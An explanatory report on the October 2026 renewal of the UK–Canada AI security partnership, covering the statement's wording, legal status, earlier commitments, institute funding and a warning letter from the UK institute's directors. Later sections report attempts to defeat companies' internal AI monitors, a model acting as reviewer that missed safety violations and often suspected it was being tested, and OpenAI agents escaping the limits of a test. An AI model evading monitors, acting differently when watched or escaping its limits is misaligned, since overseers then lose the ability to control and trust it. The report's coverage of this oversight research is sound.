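# The UK–Canada AI security partnership, renewed in October 2026

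## What the two governments announced

The UK–Canada AI security partnership is an arrangement for the two governments to work together on the dangers of advanced AI, mainly through the specialist institute each runs. It began in May 2024 as the UK–Canada Science of AI Safety Partnership. The governments renewed it on 13 October 2026 in a joint text of about 450 words, the October statement, in which they promise to work on security standards, information sharing and technical cooperation between the institutes.

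The October statement does not define "frontier AI" or "AI security". *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so what counts as frontier AI changes within months. A general-purpose model can write software, answer a medical question and plan a journey, while a narrower system might only read X-rays. *AI security* is the governments' term for protection against serious harm from frontier models, such as a criminal using one to mount a cyberattack or a model escaping the control of the people who run it. The statement also uses the older word, "safety". The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, while Canada still has an AI Safety Institute.

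An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Testers may have a model attack a deliberately vulnerable computer network and measure how far it gets, or spend days trying to get it to comply with a dangerous request it would normally refuse. Results depend a good deal on the tools, time and number of attempts that the testers allow, so two teams that want to compare findings have to plan the work together. The governments call this a coordinated evaluation.

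A government AI institute is a public body whose technical staff run such evaluations and study the underlying risks. Without one, a government has to rely largely on developers' own accounts of their models. The UK and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023 and agreed a memorandum on working together on 1 April 2024, according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). Canada was still preparing its institute when its partnership with the UK began in May 2024.

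### The visit and the text

The renewal coincided with a visit to London by Evan Solomon, Canada's Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. The Cabinet Office and Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, jointly issued *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), which went online that afternoon as a "news story". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) as a "statement", with the same wording plus an opening sentence about Solomon's visit. Neither release quotes a minister, and Narayan is named only in the British one, in the line that lists its issuers.

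Most of the text is background. The governments trace the renewal to the 2024 partnership and to a Growth and Innovation partnership signed in 2025, and they say that Canada brings expertise in AI research and the UK in testing and evaluation. They list recent diplomacy, including a call for control of frontier AI that Prime Minister Carney signed at the United Nations in September. They also recall a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Nichols (2026) reported in *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”* that the allies had urged organisations to strengthen their cyber defences before an incident grew into a serious operational and financial problem.

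The commitments themselves come in the last three paragraphs and run to about 125 words. With so little text, the choice of verbs matters.

The governments say they "will take action" on standards and give two examples. The first is collaborating on interoperable standards, meaning that meeting one country's technical standard would count, wholly or partly, towards meeting the other's. A developer that had documented its security testing for a British standard would then have less work to repeat for a Canadian one. The stated purpose is to get suitable security practices recognised and widely adopted. The second example is identifying priority areas for future cooperation on common international standards, which the governments could do by producing a list of topics.

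The two governments "will enhance" their information-sharing arrangements, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reporting. "Enhance" implies that arrangements already exist, but the governments do not describe them, so outsiders have no baseline for measuring improvement. The governments also "will share" lessons on domestic resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by people using AI or by AI systems themselves. This commitment is clear, but a single seminar might be enough to meet it.

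The document's firmest and softest wording both concern technical cooperation. The governments will "expand the focus" of the work, which includes "establishing regular exchanges" on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks, evaluation methods and best practice. This is the closest the document comes to a promise that could be checked, although the governments don't specify how often the exchanges will take place or whether they will report on them. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, so they could decide against both and still have done what they said. In 2024 they went further on staff, promising to put measures in place for professional exchanges and secondments (temporary postings of one organisation's employees to another).

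That matters because coordinated evaluations and shared staff are the activities most likely to change what either institute knows. People who run a test together learn not only the other side's conclusions, as they would in a meeting, but also how it reached them and where the method is weak. The governments do not say why they chose the cautious verb. It may be because such work needs security clearances, money and the consent of the companies whose models the institutes would test, but this is a guess.

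### What the text leaves out

The October statement sets no budget, deadline or review date, and it names no official or committee responsible for carrying it out. The governments assign cooperation by name only to the two institutes, and they name no project for them, such as a model to test, a standard to draft or a type of risk to address first.

The governments also place no duty on any AI developer to open its models to either institute, report an incident or adopt a standard. They mention "broad uptake" of good security practices but do not say who should adopt them or what would make them do so. Any access the institutes have to unreleased models must therefore come from domestic law or their own dealings with developers.

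Short announcements of this kind often leave the detail to officials. There may be money for the partnership even though no budget was announced, and each institute could pay for meetings and some joint testing from its existing funds. But without the missing details, Parliament, the press and the public have no agreed measure of success, and would find it hard to tell whether the partnership is making slow progress or doing nothing.

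### Its legal character

The October statement does not legally bind either government. Both countries take their definition of a treaty from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties: a written international agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document's title therefore does not determine whether it is a treaty. Under the UK Foreign Office's guide to practice, *Treaties and MOUs* (2022), the test is whether the two sides intend to create legally binding obligations. A peer read out this passage, including the words "there is no hybrid", in the House of Lords two months after the guide appeared (Parallel Parliament, *Working Practices (International Agreements Committee Report) Debate*, 2022).

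A treaty between the two governments would have involved their parliaments. According to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*, the UK government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can then delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it. Canadian ministers follow a similar rule as a matter of policy. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament*, they table the treaty in the House of Commons with a memorandum explaining its obligations, and wait at least 21 sitting days before taking legal steps to bring it into force. Both systems allow exceptions, including for urgent cases. Once a treaty is in force, each state must perform it in good faith.

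A memorandum of understanding (MOU) has no more legal force than a press release. Canada's policy describes such documents as "creating only moral or political commitments", and British practice is the same. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, lists both MOUs and joint communiqués as non-binding.

*‘Good’ or ‘bad’ practices on the types of provisions, terminology* (Hill, 2024), prepared for a workshop in Vienna by a treaty lawyer and Foreign Office consultant, collects drafting examples. The examples name the participants and set the date on which the document takes effect. Some allow either side to leave on six months' written notice, or provide for the two to settle disputes by negotiation. Several state expressly that the text creates no rights or obligations under international law. An official who inherits such a document knows who agreed to it and how to end it. The October statement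 has none of these provisions.

Hill also explains that drafters signal their intent by using "parties" and "shall" in treaties, and "participants" and "will" in non-binding texts. The October statement uses "will" throughout and never "shall", so it is non-binding by Hill's guide.

In the October statement, the governments say that they are deepening "the partnership agreement first signed in 2024". The word "agreement" is unexpected because British drafters are supposed to keep it out of non-binding documents, and "signed" is odder still. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) is a notice in which the two countries announced their "intent" to collaborate and said that they would work towards an MOU. The Canadian version is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. Two ministers "confirmed"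 the partnership, but neither text mentions a signature. Elsewhere in the October statement, the governments describe the partnership as "first announced" in May 2024. The most likely explanation is loose drafting. The two sides may also have later signed the MOU they had promised and never published it, but the October statement does not refer to one.

The governments also do not appear to have published a fuller agreement behind the renewal, and neither release links to one. This is only limited evidence that none exists, because a British government does not have to tell Parliament about a non-binding instrument. A minister's answer to a parliamentary question in April, *Treaties* (Chapman, 2026), explained that the government treats MOUs like other expressions of its policy and must keep some confidential because of their content or the other side's wishes. A follow-up answer in May,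 also titled *Treaties* (Malhotra, 2026), added that any department can negotiate one. Canada does keep a central registry of the MOUs its departments sign, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Welcome to the Treaty Law Division*. An unpublished document on how to handle sensitive reporting is therefore conceivable, but there is no sign that one exists.

A published MOU might not have told outsiders much more than the news story did. In January 2024 the British and Canadian technology departments agreed an MOU on computing power for AI, which the UK government published as *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024). It covers access to computing capacity, the machines' environmental impact, joint research and the training of specialists. Under its last paragraph, it is not legally binding and creates no financial obligations, and the departments left "resource commitments and timing" for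 later.

The partnership's loose form helps the institutes. Ministers could announce the renewal without waiting for either parliament, and officials can change the work as the models change. A treaty that named particular tests or risks could be out of date before it came into force. But the loose form also means that either government can let the partnership lapse without breaking any obligation or even announcing that it has done so.

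### After the announcement

Solomon went on from London to Ireland, and his closing statement was issued in Dublin on 15 October. The full title of the statement, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes successful visit to the United Kingdom and Ireland* (2026), gives the purpose of the trip as "to advance Canada's global AI leadership". It opens with how AI is changing the way countries innovate and how Canada's own capabilities are growing. Chatham House's *Sovereignty is not solitude* (2026), the publicity for a talk by Solomon at the London policy institute that month, advertised a discussion of how "trust, opportunity and sovereign control" were shaping Canada's approach to AI, economic growth and international partnership. Going by that title and publicity, the trip was at least as much about Canada's economy and independence as about the risks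 of frontier AI.

Only one independent report of the renewal seems to have appeared, *Canada, UK extend AI security partnership*, a short item in the Dutch telecoms trade publication Telecompaper. It paraphrases the official release, but says the renewed partnership would include a stronger focus on "staff exchanges and joint evaluations", whereas the governments had promised only to explore them.

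## What the 2024 agreement promised and what came of it

The two governments' recent cooperation on AI began with a memorandum on computing power, which Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, and François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, signed in Ottawa on 30 January 2024. They announced the partnership on AI safety almost four months later.

Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips, more than most universities can afford. *Canada and U.K. are allies, not rivals, on AI* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported that Donelan argued for sharing computing power because no government could match what companies such as Meta spend each year. The UK had promised £1.7 billion for new supercomputers, while Canada's AI strategy had C$40 million for research computing, so Canada seemed to have more to gain from sharing.

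The ministers signed a second, broader memorandum on science the same day. It runs for ten years and covers AI among other technologies, according to the Government of Canada's *Dual memorandums of understanding cement Canada–UK science and innovation ties* (2024).

A Canadian delegation followed up in July 2024 with a four-day visit to the UK. It included senior officials, board-level representatives of Canada's three main AI research institutes and staff of its signals intelligence agency. The UK Government's *The AI Compute Connection* describes a tour of supercomputer sites in Bristol and Edinburgh and meetings with the UK institute. The visitors wanted to learn how the British planned and bought supercomputers and decided who could use them. By then Canada had announced C$2 billion for its own computing.

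In November 2025 EPCC, the supercomputing centre in Edinburgh, signed an agreement with the Digital Research Alliance of Canada that builds on the memorandum. EPCC (2025) describes a programme for exchanging knowledge on topics such as access rules, job scheduling and secure data, but does not mention either country's researchers using the other's machines. In the UK Government's *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services*, Solomon said the deal "unlocks world-class computing power", but the same release describes experts sharing ideas on how to build and run computers. That week Solomon also said that Canada's planned C$700 million supercomputer would serve Canadian research first (Osman, 2025, *Canada’s supercomputer is for Canadian research and development first, says AI Minister*). The memorandum has led to useful advice, but there is no public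 sign of shared machine time.

### Testing, staff and priority access

The governments announced the 2024 partnership on 20 May, the day before the AI summit in Seoul. Canada did not establish its institute until that November, so several of the promises concerned a body that did not yet exist.

The first promise was to create "pathways" for sharing expertise in testing. Donelan had already told Hemmadi in January that the UK would share information about its tests and their results with Canada, noting that both countries belong to the Five Eyes. Both institutes have since taken part in joint international testing exercises, but the October statement does not mention any test the two have run as a pair.

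Remarks by the UK Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, in April 2026 offer a little more evidence. The UK institute had just found in tests that Claude Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic, could exploit security weaknesses. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and named Canada, France and Germany as countries the UK would work with. She does not seem to have singled out Canada as an established partner, though she may have had no reason to when briefing reporters.

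The governments also promised measures to support secondments, which the UK government summarised as "a new secondments initiative". There is no public report of anyone being posted from one institute to the other, but this is weak evidence that nobody was, since a posting between two small technical teams would rarely make the news. The wording of the renewal is better evidence, because governments with a working secondment scheme would have little reason to say, two years later, that they were "exploring" staff exchanges.

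The UK and Canada have planned other joint work in more detail. In December 2025 the UK announced a British–Canadian research network on semiconductors that would include exchanges and secondments. The network had £1.16 million from a British research council and a named professor in charge.

The most specific promise in 2024 was that the UK institute would share its allocation on the AI Research Resource with the Canadian institute for their joint research. The Resource is the UK's publicly funded computing facilities for AI research, and the UK institute had priority access to it. The accounts of the July 2024 visit and the Edinburgh agreement do not record whether the sharing happened. The offer was useful only if the institutes had a joint project that needed this computing power, and the governments did not name one.

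### The programme with the US institute

The two institutes also intended to work with their US counterpart on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the parts of society where people use AI, such as hospitals and financial markets. For example, a researcher might try to limit the spread of fake images by changing how social media platforms work rather than changing the models that generate the images.

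Two days after the partnership was announced, Donelan launched a programme on this subject in Seoul, with up to £8.5 million in grants. The UK Government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* names two British organisations as delivery partners and says only that the UK institute "will aim to collaborate" with institutes abroad. It quotes Champagne in support but mentions no Canadian money. Applicants had to be based in the UK but could work with researchers elsewhere.

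The UK AI Security Institute chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications and gave each up to £200,000, so this first round cost at most £4 million. Its *Strengthening AI resilience* does not name the Canadian or US institute as a partner. One of the 20 projects has Canadian members. Its researchers, from Oxford, McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, are studying how AI agents could help establish whether information is true. The UK therefore delivered a programme on the promised subject, but apparently not the three-way one the governments had described.

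A three-way programme became less likely in June 2025, when the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still testing models for safety and vulnerabilities. MacKenzie, writing for a US advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a new name for the same core mission. But "systemic" safety is a broad social subject, and it fits poorly with a centre meant to be industry's main point of contact for testing.

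### Scientific reports, the network and standards

The governments expected their institutes to "jointly advance" international reports on AI risk, such as the one now called the International AI Safety Report. That report reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well people can manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it.

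The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February, with more than 100 expert authors. The UK government commissioned it and the UK institute houses its secretariat, according to the report's press release. Bengio (2026) lists Canada among more than 30 countries and organisations that nominated members of the advisory panel. The report thus combines British organisation with Canadian scientific leadership. Little of this is due to the partnership, though, because Bengio was already leading the work for the UK in January 2024. The Canadian institute's own contribution is less clear.

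The promise to help develop an international network has the clearest outcome. Both countries joined the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) the day after announcing their partnership. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists both among the network's ten initial members, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. The network was a group effort launched by the US commerce secretary, and it would probably have gone ahead without a separate agreement between London and Ottawa.

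Regular exchanges on standards are harder to trace, because officials can hold them by telephone and leave no public record. The broader science memorandum also commits both countries to exchanging expertise on international standards, and its joint committee meets every two years, according to the UK Government's *Dual agreements cement UK-Canada science and innovation ties*. In the October statement, the governments still plan to identify "priority areas" for common standards, so any exchanges that took place do not seem to have produced an agreed list.

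### The missing memorandum and the 2025 partnership

In May 2024, the governments promised to work towards a memorandum on AI safety. They do not appear to have published one, and they made a similar promise a year later.

Prime Ministers Keir Starmer and Mark Carney met in Ottawa on 15 June 2025 and announced a Growth and Innovation Partnership covering trade, AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, nuclear energy and other subjects. The UK Government's *Joint statement* (2025) sets out a plan to collaborate on frontier AI "to support our national security". This was to include "a partnership agreement" to strengthen the two institutes' existing collaboration.

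Both governments planned to sign memorandums with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Cohere would work with the Canadian institute, develop its plans for data centres in Canada, and expand in the UK. The prime ministers linked both deals to their countries' existing collaboration on AI tools for security and intelligence. In a separate part of the statement, on defence and security, they agreed to explore research partnerships on gaps in AI security. They also asked a new trade working group to consider cooperation on "sovereign" AI infrastructure, a term governments use for computing facilities under national control.

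By mid-2025 the leaders were treating AI both as an industry to promote and as a national security concern. They were also asking the Canadian institute to collaborate with a developer the government wanted to see grow. An institute can learn a lot from working closely with a company, but the relationship becomes awkward if the institute later has to publish unfavourable test results for that company's model.

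Ministers from the two countries signed a memorandum on digital government and the digital economy in December 2025. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025) adds that the countries will "continue to collaborate on AI safety and security" through their institutes. It does not mention the partnership agreement promised in June.

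Neither government seems to object to this kind of document. The UK signed a memorandum with Australia in May 2026, and the UK Government expected the two countries' institutes to share insights on AI capabilities, research emerging risks and develop good practice in testing. Canada also has one with Australia, which covers joint research and the exchange of evaluation methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The British and Canadian governments may have felt they already worked together closely enough not to need one. Alternatively, the October statement may be the agreement the prime ministers promised, sixteen months late and in a looser form.

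The statement refers to an "agreement first signed in 2024", but its drafter may have confused the partnership with two memorandums that Donelan and Champagne signed that year. The statement also describes the 2025 partnership as "signed", but the prime ministers' own text says they "announced" it.

### The Alignment Project

The largest documented piece of joint work is the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK institute and launched in July 2025. The 2024 text did not include it. *Alignment* research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control, including in situations their developers did not foresee.

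Canada contributed C$1 million to the fund through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs part of the Canadian institute's research programme. The fund began with C$29 million (£15.9 million) (Government of Canada, 2025), so Canada's share was about 3%. Other backers included Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, plus computing time and introductions to private investors.

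The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The UK institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI safety institute had joined, and total funding had risen to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about ten times what Canada gave. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. This design is meant to make the system's reasoning easier for people to inspect and to reduce the risk of deception.

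In February 2026, CIFAR announced four Canadian projects as part of the same initiative. Each receives C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first-year total is C$660,000.

- Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, is using game theory to look for provable limits on how groups of AI agents can misbehave.
- Linglong Kong, at the University of Alberta, is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has developed bad behaviour.
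- Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, is generating artificial data from particle physics. Because the researchers know exactly what is in the data, they can check what a model has learned from it.
- Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, is adapting statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often a language model fails when failures are very uncommon.

Jiang's project is the closest to the institutes' own testing. If a model breaks its rules once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will almost certainly miss the fault, but with millions of users it would occur every day. Better estimates of how often such rare failures happen would let testers compare two models that showed no failures in testing.

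Canada's money seems to have gone to researchers in Canada, who also receive computing resources and expert support through the larger project. The UK institute says its alignment team can advise grant holders throughout their work. That could put British government researchers in regular contact with Canadian academics, which is close to what the governments had in mind in 2024. The arrangement does not require the two institutes to test a model together or share confidential results.

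The fund's future is uncertain. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the first grants, it said the next round would open in the summer. Its later notice, *The Alignment Project*, says applications are closed and a similar programme is "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The October statement does not mention the project, even though it would have been the easiest success to cite.

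### How the text changed

The table compares what the governments said they would do in each text.

| Subject | 2024 partnership | October statement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Create pathways for sharing expertise | Hold regular exchanges on methods; explore coordinated evaluations |
| Staff | Put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | Explore staff exchanges |
| Joint research | Identify priority areas together | No specific commitment |
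| Computing | Share resources, including the UK institute's priority access | No mention |
| US institute | Collaborate on systemic AI safety | No mention |
| Memorandum on AI safety | Work towards one | No mention |
| Scientific reports | Expect the institutes to advance them jointly | No mention |
| Standards | Exchange information regularly | Collaborate on interoperable standards; identify priorities for common ones |
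| Sensitive information | No mention | Use Five Eyes channels where appropriate |
| Resilience | Covered in part by systemic AI safety | Share lessons from each country |

Some of the omissions may have simple explanations. The Edinburgh agreement covers cooperation on computing separately, and Canada now plans to have a large computer of its own. The scientific report no longer needs support from a bilateral text. The US is not named but remains a member of the Five Eyes, so it could still receive some of what the two countries share.

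The loss of joint research is harder to explain. The Alignment Project is the best evidence that the two institutes can achieve something together, and the governments begin the October statement by praising Canada's strength in research. Yet all the technical commitments that follow concern testing, staff and information sharing. The governments describe the UK as the senior partner in testing, so Canada may mostly learn from British work.

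Resilience is not an entirely new aim, since the British grants for systemic AI safety were already meant to increase "societal resilience". The method has changed, however. In 2024 the governments planned a research programme, and now they offer to compare experience.

### From "safety" to "security"

The 2024 partnership was about AI safety, and its successor is about AI security. In their October statement, the governments do not explain the change.

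When the UK renamed its institute in February 2025, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, criticised the decision to leave out bias, which can harm people when an AI system helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

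The UK institute's grants suggest that the critics had a point, but that the change was narrower than the new name might imply: the institute moved away from everyday harms but kept its interest in the loss of control over AI. Its systemic safety programme, which predates the renaming, funded research on workers' skills, privacy and disinformation. The next scheme opened on 5 March 2025, three weeks after the change of name. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get round a model's safeguards among its subjects. The Alignment Project, which came later still, deals with keeping AI under human control, a central concern of safety researchers long before governments called it security.

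Unlike Britain, Canada still calls its institute a safety institute, and in November 2025 CIFAR launched research networks on AI-generated evidence in court and on linguistic inequality. Neither subject fits easily under the British definition of security. The partnership may therefore cover only part of the Canadian institute's work, unless officials use the promise on resilience to include the rest.

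The word "security" may also affect how much the public learns. Calling the work security makes it easier to involve intelligence agencies and to share a dangerous finding before anyone has fixed the problem. It also gives officials a ready reason to keep results secret, including those outside researchers would need to check whether the tests were any good.

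## What each institute can do

The UK institute tests frontier models itself, sometimes before release. The Canadian institute mainly funds other people's research. Neither institute can require a company to hand over a model.

### Origins and place in government

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, aimed to prevent progress in AI from surprising Britain or the world, and included both safety and security in the institute's remit. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, announced a change of name at the Munich Security Conference, but this changed the institute's emphasis more than its area of work.

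The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government broke up the department. Responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the civil service's own use of AI passed to the Cabinet Office under its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), so the Cabinet Office issued the October statement.

The institute now has a shorter route to the prime minister. But the officials who test models for danger share a department with officials who promote AI use in the civil service, and a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is meant to pursue AI's benefits for growth. The reorganisation may also have disturbed relations with Canada, since the department that agreed the 2024 partnership no longer exists. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the old department.

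Canada's federal budget of April 2024 set aside C$50 million over five years to create the Canadian institute. The Prime Minister's office described this as part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, so safety received about 2% of the money. The government launched the institute that November inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a department whose main job is economic growth. Like the UK institute, it therefore answers to a minister who also wants more people to use AI.

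Canada divided its institute's research into two streams. CIFAR runs the investigator-led stream, in which academics propose projects and compete for grants. The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, leads the government-directed stream, in which officials choose the questions, for example on cyber security. Many of the academics work at or with the three national AI institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

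A professor with a CIFAR grant can study something no official asked about, and will usually want to publish the results. The Council's staff can more easily take on confidential work for a minister or an ally. British testers who need a partner for a sensitive test would probably turn to the Council's government-directed stream, though Canada owes most of its scientific reputation to its academics.

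### People and money

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the UK institute's directors. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026. She gave up both full-time jobs because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

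Leung helped build the institute's technical research and stepped back about two weeks before the governments renewed the partnership. As vice-chair, she can still advise on strategy and keep up contacts abroad. Someone else has to decide each week which models the teams test and whether they can spare anyone for a Canadian project.

On the Canadian side, CIFAR chose two academics as the first co-directors of its research programme: Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who works on the security of machine learning. Their fields suit the programme, which covers AI's effects on the courts as well as the behaviour of models.

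In 2025 the UK institute said it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding. Funding is easier to compare than staff numbers, because many of the people doing the Canadian institute's research are university employees with other duties. Canada's original C$50 million came to C$10 million a year, or about £5.5 million at the exchange rate the governments used for the Alignment Project in mid-2025. On those figures, Britain was spending roughly twelve times as much.

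Both governments have since promised more. Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 included C$50 million for the institute (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). From the report, this appears to be new money, which would double the total to C$100 million. The strategy also set aside C$130 million to turn AI research into businesses and funded about 70 more CIFAR research chairs.

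HM Treasury announced Britain's increase in October, eleven days after the renewal, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The package included £120 million for the UK institute, according to Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026). At the same exchange rate, that is more than four times Canada's C$50 million. The sums may cover different numbers of years, so they cannot show whether the gap in annual spending has narrowed.

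### Access to unreleased models

Testing a model before its release can reveal dangerous faults while the developer still has time to fix them. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to allow such tests, but the agreement was voluntary. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised concerns in 2024 about press reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had been unable to examine some models. The institute gave a more positive account that year, saying it had tested one frontier model before release and was seeing "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts could be true, because one company may have cooperated while another did not.

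The AI Security Institute's access has since grown. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing frontier systems in areas that matter to national security. The government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the safeguards were improving and the institute was helping companies strengthen them. The institute also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

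In July 2026 the AI Security Institute described its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier AI companies use internally to watch for bad behaviour by their own AI. Outsiders cannot buy or download these monitors, so the companies had to give the testers access, which exposed a weakness in their own defences. Granting this access is a better sign of trust than sharing a finished product a few days before its launch.

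The Canadian institute has much less to show in public. In 2025 the two prime ministers announced a link with the developer Cohere, whose models are aimed at businesses and are less capable than the leading American ones. There seems to be no record of pre-release testing in Canada comparable to Britain's. Canada needs no permission to examine *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. These include the strongest Chinese models, so a Canadian team could gain useful experience without an agreement with any company, though only on models that had already been released.

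### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026 the UK institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn about the pace of AI development. Burnham published the four-page letter the next day and read two passages to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. The transcript is in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that AI companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up their work. The directors did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. They thought AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control the systems,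 though they said they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

They supported the warning with figures from the companies. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that Anthropic said AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. These are the companies' own measures, and "led by AI" could mean several things, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain a rise of that size in six months.

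The institute also has its own measurements of the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete without help. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that this length had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months. That raises the yearly increase from just under threefold to more than fivefold. The strongest models released since February have improved even faster.

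The directors told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe. Current methods have "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Faisal gives an example from the institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. Companies increasingly use one AI system to check the work of another. As a reviewer, the model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it read. When it could also see a *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, it missed them in 51%. The model suspected a test in 85% of runs, so it is unclear how it would behave when it believed it was not being tested.

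In the October statement, the governments promised to exchange "best practice" in evaluation. Less than seven weeks later, the directors of the more experienced institute said in their letter to the prime minister that the best available methods might not be good enough for the next systems. British testers can teach their Canadian colleagues a great deal about finding faults, but they do not have a reliable way to prevent those faults.

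### The argument over legal powers

Britain's Labour government first intended to give the UK institute a legal basis. In its reply to a parliamentary committee, it agreed that AI needed specific legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for companies building the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited press reports of a bill that would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and move the UK institute to arm's length from ministers.

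The promise weakened during 2025. In March, when an MP asked about regulatory powers for the institute, the minister Feryal Clark still spoke of an ambition to legislate. Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also promised a public consultation. In July, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said in answer to a similar question that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October.

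Regulating AI at the point of use works well when it has an obvious setting. A medical regulator can judge software that reads X-rays, and a financial regulator can judge a system that approves loans. But if a general-purpose model can help someone attack a power station, the danger exists before any regulated industry uses the model, when no sector regulator would normally inspect it.

Pressure for stronger powers grew after July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later in September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told another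 committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The institute gave evidence in the House of Commons on 13 October, the day the governments announced the renewal. MPs heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They then asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind how they worked with the institute, and heard from its representatives last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) had complained to de Zoete that a request for a meeting had gone almost two months without confirmation.

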